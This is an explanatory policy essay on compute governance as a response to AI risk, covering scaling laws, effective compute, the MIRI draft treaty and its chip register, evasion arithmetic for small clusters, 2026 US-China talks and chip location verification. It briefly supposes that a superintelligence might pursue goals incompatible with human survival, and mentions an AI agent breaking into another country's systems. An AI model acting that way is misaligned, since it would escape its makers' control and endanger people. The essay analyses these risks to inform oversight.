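# Compute limits and chip monitoring as a response to AI risk, and the assumptions they rest on

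## Compute, algorithms and data as inputs to AI capability

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI through the chips it runs on. In its stricter forms, governments would record where AI chips are and who holds them (chip monitoring), and would forbid any training run above a set amount of computing power (a compute cap). People who propose such measures mostly fear that future AI systems could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. They focus on chips because chips are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily share data, algorithms and finished models, whereas AI chips come from a very concentrated supply chain and a government can count them and withhold them from buyers.

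Limiting chips limits AI only to the extent that AI capability depends on chips. If a developer can build a dangerous system with a few chips, or keep improving a system without adding any, even a perfect register of every AI chip would not prevent this. Supporters of strict limits accept this point. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two conditions for a limit on training to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and the models that people can train below the limit must stay harmless. Judging whether these conditions hold requires some understanding of what goes into a model.

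### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Using the model after training is called inference. Sastry and colleagues describe three technical inputs to the process, which are data, algorithms and compute, and all three require human talent. "Algorithms" covers both the network's design and the training method.

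The chips are mostly GPUs, which manufacturers first developed for graphics. Developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, housed in a data centre with its own cooling and a large power supply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, from FLOP/s, the number a chip performs per second. Based on figures in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, one Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used for comparison, performs around 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

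A short formula gives the compute of a training run:

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a single token costs about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and the run repeats it D times.

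*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s could do this in about a week at full rated speed, which they don't reach in practice. The formula is only approximate. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while the figure in the paper is 5.76 × 10^23. An error of that size matters little to rules with thresholds set in powers of ten.

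Inference skips the adjusting step, so generating a token takes only about 2N FLOP. For Chinchilla that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, and by this arithmetic the training run used as much compute as generating some 4 trillion tokens. A developer also needs to train a model only once and can then copy it freely. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and then run on a cluster of only a few. This is why most proposals aim at training, since a rule covering every machine able to run a dangerous model would have to apply much more widely.

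### What scaling laws predict

The main evidence that more FLOP yields more capability is a set of empirical regularities known as scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss of each, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. (Formally, loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.) Loss fell along smooth power laws as parameters, data and compute grew, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11 per cent. The returns diminish predictably, so a developer can estimate the gain from a larger compute budget before using it.

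Kaplan and colleagues did less well on how to divide the budget. Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed C can train a big model on little data or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with a formula that makes the trade-off visible:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L₀ is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The middle term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the added loss from training on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as big on only 1.8 times as much data. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run, which distorted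 comparisons between short and long runs.

Chinchilla tested a new way of splitting compute between model size and training data. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0. The team also made some smaller changes to the training recipe, so the new split doesn't explain quite all of the improvement. The gain came from better knowledge of how to use the chips and from more training text. The smaller model also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run.

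The equal-growth rule has held up reasonably well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other teams have reproduced it, though one found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data are of higher quality. The quality of data therefore matters as well as the quantity, and a cap on FLOP does not limit quality. Developers also deliberately train small models for longer than the rule prescribes, because smaller models cost less to run.

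Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which abilities or dangers will appear at a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Models have got worse at some tasks with scale, at least for a while, and have seemed to improve suddenly at others. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Hoffmann and colleagues provide a small example of the gap between performance and risk. Chinchilla was plainly a better model than Gopher, but 25,000 of its unprompted samples were about as toxic as Gopher's (a mean score of 0.087 against 0.081). Heim and Koessler still favour compute thresholds, because training compute is easy to measure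 and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But they want a threshold to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing, and would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### The bitter lesson, and what it assumes

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a broader argument for the importance of compute. The computer scientist Rich Sutton looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build in human knowledge of the problem, which helped for a time, but general methods that could use more computation then overtook this approach. In 1997, for example, deep search on special hardware beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of people who had worked on capturing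 human understanding of the game.

Supporters of chip controls can fairly cite Sutton's lesson, because if capability comes from computation in the end, limiting computation limits capability. But Sutton attributes the pattern ultimately to the steadily falling cost of computation, and he remarks in passing that if the available computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways left to improve performance. A compute cap would make computation constant by law, so his reasoning suggests that researchers would turn to cleverness and make real gains in the short run. He also thinks that building in human knowledge plateaus, which would make a cap more effective. We can't tell from his cases how well a cap would work, since they all come from decades in which computation kept getting cheaper. Cleverness also includes finding general methods that waste less computation, as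 Hoffmann and colleagues did.

### Effective compute

To put chips and cleverness on one scale, researchers use a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If today's methods reach a given level of performance with a tenth of the compute that base-year methods needed, A is 10. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency in much the same way, as the inverse of the training compute required for a given capability. They give the example that a developer in 2026 could match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about 700 times less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the idea earlier, to estimate how much compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models until they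 matched 2018 models.

Now suppose that a treaty freezes C at 10^25 FLOP and that A doubles every year (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic). With C frozen, E grows at the same rate as A, so it rises from 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 in three years. The best permitted model is then as good as one that would have taken eight times the permitted compute when the treaty began.

The cap has still slowed the growth of E. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If C had continued to grow at that pace, E would have grown eightfold a year and reached 512 times its starting value after three years, compared with 8 times under the cap. A freeze on C removes one of two sources of growth, so its effect depends on the size of the other. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from a Washington think tank, projected that by the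 late 2020s or early 2030s developers would train models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about a million times its effective compute. In that projection, compute and algorithms each contribute a thousandfold increase. A ban on exceeding GPT-4's compute would therefore still have allowed a thousandfold rise in effective compute, if algorithms had kept improving regardless.

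The formula is shaky because A has no fixed value. Heim and Koessler note that it has a value only relative to a chosen measure of performance, and A for next-token loss may differ from A for, say, writing software. A may also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed, as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single number is enough if f is constant, but if f rises with C, a method could cut the compute needed by a large factor for a company with a huge cluster and hardly at all for a university laboratory.

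A developer can use a gain in efficiency to reach an existing level of capability with less compute, or to reach a higher level with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures these two effects separately. They pose different problems for chip controls. The first lets groups with few chips reach what used to be the frontier, while the second lets frontier capabilities keep improving even if compute stays under the cap.

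### Three questions about algorithmic efficiency

Whether a limit on C restrains AI for long therefore comes down to the behaviour of A, and three questions about it:

1. Does A grow quickly?
2. Does the growth of A itself need compute?
3. Can AI systems drive the growth of A?

The estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collects range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, a compute cap would hold for some time, while at the high end it would be obsolete almost at once.

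The speed of past gains would not settle the question, though, because C was growing at the same time. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. Hoffmann and colleagues needed those 400 models to find a better way to divide a compute budget. If most progress is like that, or if the best methods help only in very large runs, then a freeze on C would slow A too, and the cap would have a larger effect than in the example above. But a cap would probably not have stopped the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors used about as much data and compute as others already had.

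The last question matters most if AI systems take over much of the research. Better algorithms would then yield more capable AI, which would find further improvements, possibly with no increase in chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop need not produce runaway progress, because ideas may become harder to find or the work may stall for lack of experimental compute, data or human judgement. But if the loop is strong, even the focus on training stops making sense, because on Barnett's account, models that can automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

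## The case for strict limits and what the proposals demand

Supporters of strict limits know that better algorithms could wear a compute cap down, and they want one anyway. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, takes very large numbers of specialised chips to build.
3. Governments can find those chips, count them and withhold them.
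4. Governments can therefore control frontier AI by controlling chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers don't write an AI system's goals by hand. Training sets its parameters, which can number in the trillions, and nobody can yet tell from them what the system will pursue. A superintelligence might therefore pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Scher and colleagues don't claim to prove that this will happen, but they think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more if someone builds AI that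 can outperform humans at all tasks.

Survey answers about an unprecedented event are weak evidence, but the argument can hold even if the number is quite uncertain. Scher and colleagues point out that societies already take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives. It's harder to show that the remedy would work. A 10 per cent risk justifies a huge sacrifice only if the sacrifice removes much of the risk, which depends on how well chips can be controlled.

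### Why chips, and how much their price proves

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a convenient thing to govern:

- Detectability: large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- Excludability: a government can stop particular people or companies from getting chips.
- Quantifiability: developers can measure and report computing power, and others can verify the figure.
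- Supply chain concentration: a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Their options range from reports by cloud providers and an international chip registry to physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together. They differ over which of these would be desirable, and they do not conclude that governments should cap training. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They also list ways compute governance could fail, including through algorithmic progress and specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute.

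The four-step argument depends mainly on the claim that frontier AI needs many chips. Supporters of a cap need the stronger claim that *dangerous* AI needs many chips and will continue to need them. The claims differ because which systems count as frontier depends on the date, but whether a system is dangerous does not. If today's most capable system is dangerous, better algorithms could later allow developers to match it with far fewer chips, even though the frontier systems of that time may still need enormous clusters.

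AI companies' spending on chips is decent evidence that, with current methods, more chips produce better models. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 100,000 chips at the top of Barnett's range for a frontier model would cost around $3 billion, not including the building and electricity. A company that knew how to get the same result from a hundred chips would presumably buy only a hundred.

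AI companies' chip purchases are weak evidence that nobody could build a dangerous model with fewer chips. Many of the chips are used to serve customers, not to train models. Competition also drives spending. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described US frontier developers as "rarely more than a few months apart". In a race that close, a company might pay billions for a lead that a patient rival could match a year later with better methods. The companies also chose to spend on chips while chips were legal and for sale, so their budgets don't show what they could manage under a cap.

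### Reporting thresholds and export controls

The mildest measures are already law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It may argue that the model is safe despite its size. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

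A thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about nine and a half months to reach the European threshold and nearly eight years to reach the Californian one, so both laws concern only developers with large clusters. Crossing either threshold triggers duties, much as Heim and Koessler recommend in describing a threshold as a first filter, but neither law forbids a training run of any size.

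Export controls go further by denying chips to particular buyers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Nvidia H200 is the best processor Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The US Commerce Department has also restricted access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, which Chinese organisations had been able to rent. These controls change who is ahead but don't limit the total amount of computing power, so a developer in California can still train as large a model as it can afford.

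Export controls may also weaken the supply-chain concentration that a global cap would rely on. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump saying of Chinese buyers that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". TechRadar quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is ordering few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, the concentration will last for a while. But a control that pushes a rival to build its own factories reduces the leverage that a later treaty would need.

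### From a threshold to a cap

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a compute cap in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The treaty's main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Signatories would also prepare and test plans for AI emergencies. The ban would go further than the laws in Europe and California, which allow developers to exceed a compute threshold but require those that do to disclose information about their work.

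Scher and colleagues, who like Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. Governments that joined would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Some developers had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

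The proposed limit is deliberately low. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and proponents think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A low limit also leaves some room for algorithms to improve before models at the limit become dangerous. Proponents cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since it required naval powers to scrap ships they had already built.

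Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, while smaller runs would not. Before a run in this range, the developer would hand over its training code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Chinchilla, the 2022 model from the previous section, used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so training it would require permission under these rules.

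The draft agreement also covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP trained by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, so the draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training that shapes and extends what a finished model can do. People could keep using the old models but could not legally make large changes to them. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main limit, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

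The draft would also require each government, within 120 days, to find every set of chips with a combined processing speed greater than that of 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit. A register, updated at least every 90 days, would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would need approval to move chips. Private companies could keep their data centres, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a larger site and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues compare to ordinary cloud computing. Another article would restrict research into better algorithms.

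The United States and China would lead as the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body could change the compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can reliably make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, a problem known as alignment. They think this could take decades.

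Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign soon, and they say the political will does not exist. They propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and to add obligations as support grows. Governments could phase in the hardware rules by site size. In one example, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the system in the first 10 days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They acknowledge that a slower schedule would give a cheating state more time to hide chips.

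### What 16 chips can do

The limit on unregistered hardware and the limits on training depend on each other. A government can't watch a training run on chips it doesn't know about, so the largest legal unregistered cluster should be too slow to break the important rules. Whether it is too slow is a matter of arithmetic:

time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. Sixteen H100s, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 per cent utilisation, together perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would take about 156 million seconds, or roughly five years, to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP.

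Scher and colleagues make the less forgiving assumption that the cheat uses 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, and reaches 50 per cent utilisation. Together these changes make the cluster 2.5 times as fast.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Permission needed above this | 18 days | 7.3 days |
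| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training above this | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this | 5 years | 2 years |

The faster figures are safer to plan with, because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. On those figures, the main ban holds up fairly well. Scher and colleagues call a two-year run "somewhat impractical", and a developer who attempted one would end up with a model that was modest even by 2025 standards. The permission rule would be easy to break in secret, but Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

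The limit on post-training is the hardest to enforce. Someone with $500,000 of unregistered chips could download a powerful old model and reach the limit on modifying it in between ten weeks and six months. Continuing past the limit would be illegal, but the hardware rule would do little to prevent it. How much this matters depends on how much new capability 10^23 FLOP of post-training can add, which could increase as methods improve.

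Someone might also combine several small clusters. Ten sets of 16 H100s, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months even at the slower rate, for about $5 million. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if their owners network them to share a workload, even if they are in different buildings. Scher and colleagues also considered a limit of eight H100-equivalents, but small clusters are hard to find, and the team expects even a limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce.

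### The price, and the states that stay outside

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. They also concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that a government could abuse the system, since it would centralise AI hardware and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

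That answer assumes an obedient superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues elsewhere treat as unlikely to be the first kind built. It is most persuasive to readers who are more hopeful about alignment than they are, and who therefore worry about tyranny. Such readers might reasonably prefer a milder remedy, such as public oversight of the companies, to decades of chip monitoring run by the US and China.

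Scher and colleagues also accept a risk in their draft to preserve the benefits of current AI. They let existing chips keep running old models, so a government that quit the agreement could start using those chips for training straight away. Under a stricter version, the parties would destroy the chips and the factories. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to react.

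Proponents of strict limits oppose waiting until the danger is clearer, mainly because nobody can reliably predict at what point a model becomes dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would have to control inference too, which requires more invasive monitoring. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. These are good reasons to have the monitoring ready early, but they are less convincing as reasons to impose the full ban now, because the harm from a premature ban could last for decades.

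A familiar objection to any such treaty is that states that don't join will keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and did nothing about everyone else, they estimate that the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

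Scher and colleagues reply that two such powerful states, once convinced of the danger, could get nearly every other state to join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face sanctions and a ban on buying AI chips or the machines that make them. If one persisted, members could act to disrupt its project. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. It has accepted nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

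This is a reasonable answer for a small or medium-sized state that has to import its chips. It gets weaker as more countries learn to make them, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to start soon. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than it looks, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived this, but Scher and colleagues believe it could not survive a single unauthorised superintelligence, so their agreement would have to work far better than the treaty it resembles. The two leading states would be the hardest to stop from defecting, since most frontier developers are based there and neither state answers to a higher authority.

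### Pacing as a middle course

In 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called on governments to "pace" AI development. That August, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues, responded with a more moderate plan. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, see good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much such automation will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be, and they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They want governments to prepare for pacing now so that the option exists.

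Their version of pacing would be triggered by what AI systems can do in research, rather than by FLOP. Governments would first specify how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, governments would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

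A developer can estimate FLOP before a run starts, but a FLOP limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. A limit on automated research avoids that problem because it concerns the capability itself, but how much of a company's research AI is doing is hard to define and mostly visible only from inside the company. This is why so much of the plan is about information. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish what they know about automation, and want Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks, including incidents.

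Fist and colleagues test every measure against five criteria. It should target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, allow useful AI to keep spreading, impose little burden if the danger proves small, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. The MIRI draft would badly fail at least the third, since it would impose an enormous burden if the danger proved small. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China to gain time and negotiating leverage, while Scher and colleagues would give up that lead in exchange for a halt on both sides. Both groups want better technology for verifying agreements between states that don't trust each other.

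Some heads of AI companies have since moved towards supporting government limits. The Business Times reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei asked for the federal government to have the power to halt AI development temporarily, and for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. He also backed three export-control bills, including one to track Nvidia chips sold abroad more closely. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Neither proposal, as reported, defines its limit in FLOP.

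### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The MIRI draft needs the United States and China to act together. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the sense that worries Scher and colleagues.

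Shortly before the Trump-Xi summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions with China, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent from one country breaking into computer systems in the other. One of them, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

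The November meetings added a little. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ notes that nobody gave details of their content or timing, and that Trump promised in the same briefing to keep pushing for data centres in the United States. Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but TechRadar found no public explanation of how anyone would monitor compliance.

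US officials met on 3 December with six companies that had signed the Trump administration's AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the resulting milestones, which include an external auditor for each company by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of these commitments, as announced, caps training compute or requires a government to declare its chips, though an auditor might learn a good deal about what a company's models do. Even the first stage of the MIRI plan, which involves mutual transparency, had barely begun.

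Experts from the two countries had gone somewhat further than their governments. In September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), members of an unofficial dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with nuclear command or launches a cyber operation, leaving leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. These proposals are for managing a crisis and would help even if neither country ever limited training. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, is more relevant to a compute cap. The researchers examine how governments could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that another country can check, whether through oversight, technical proof or the computing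 infrastructure itself. They caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that arrangements both countries could accept will need more research and testing.

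## How chips would be counted, located and inspected

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split this work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, finding older chips that are already in use, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms that could help, on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

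Both studies are mainly about whether the technology could work. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, explicitly leave out questions of law, commerce and national sovereignty, which may well be harder to resolve than the technical ones.

### From the factory to the buyer

Chips are easiest to count during production, because so few companies take part. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Inspectors at these sites could record each chip's serial number during fabrication, testing and packaging, and then compare the totals. A factory that understated its output would have trouble explaining all the memory it had used.

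These records would show how many chips exist and when each one left the factory, but not where it went next. They also would not cover factories outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet make frontier AI chips in secret, because the plant would be too big and complex to hide. They consider this kind of tracking feasible now, so the main difficulty is getting companies and their governments to let inspectors in.

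A register of sales would then link each serial number to an owner. Without such a register, the research organisation Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. A government with the power to demand answers, which Epoch lacked, could presumably trace many more. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Epoch looked for the data centres, it identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large ones.

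A sales record also goes out of date when somebody resells a chip, and smugglers won't report the resale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed. That figure measures purchases rather than proven smuggling, and the company denies wrongdoing. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

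### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check could reveal that a chip has left the country covered by its export licence. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, provided the key has stayed secret. The delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

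Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, half of that time is the journey one way, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × t / 2

A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, since cables don't run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. If the server is in Singapore, a 10 ms reply rules out any data centre in mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km away. With several servers, each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

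Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. With one server, that accuracy would require keeping unexplained delay below about a third of a millisecond. An error of 20 miles hardly matters for most export controls, which are concerned with countries, but it is a serious problem for a register that lists chips by facility, such as the one proposed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a circle that size can contain a whole city and all its data centres.

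Companies and politicians disagree about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that the technology is readily available. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says working prototypes already run on H100s.

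On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's server collects readings from the chips and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has used such readings, together with network delays, to estimate where chips are.

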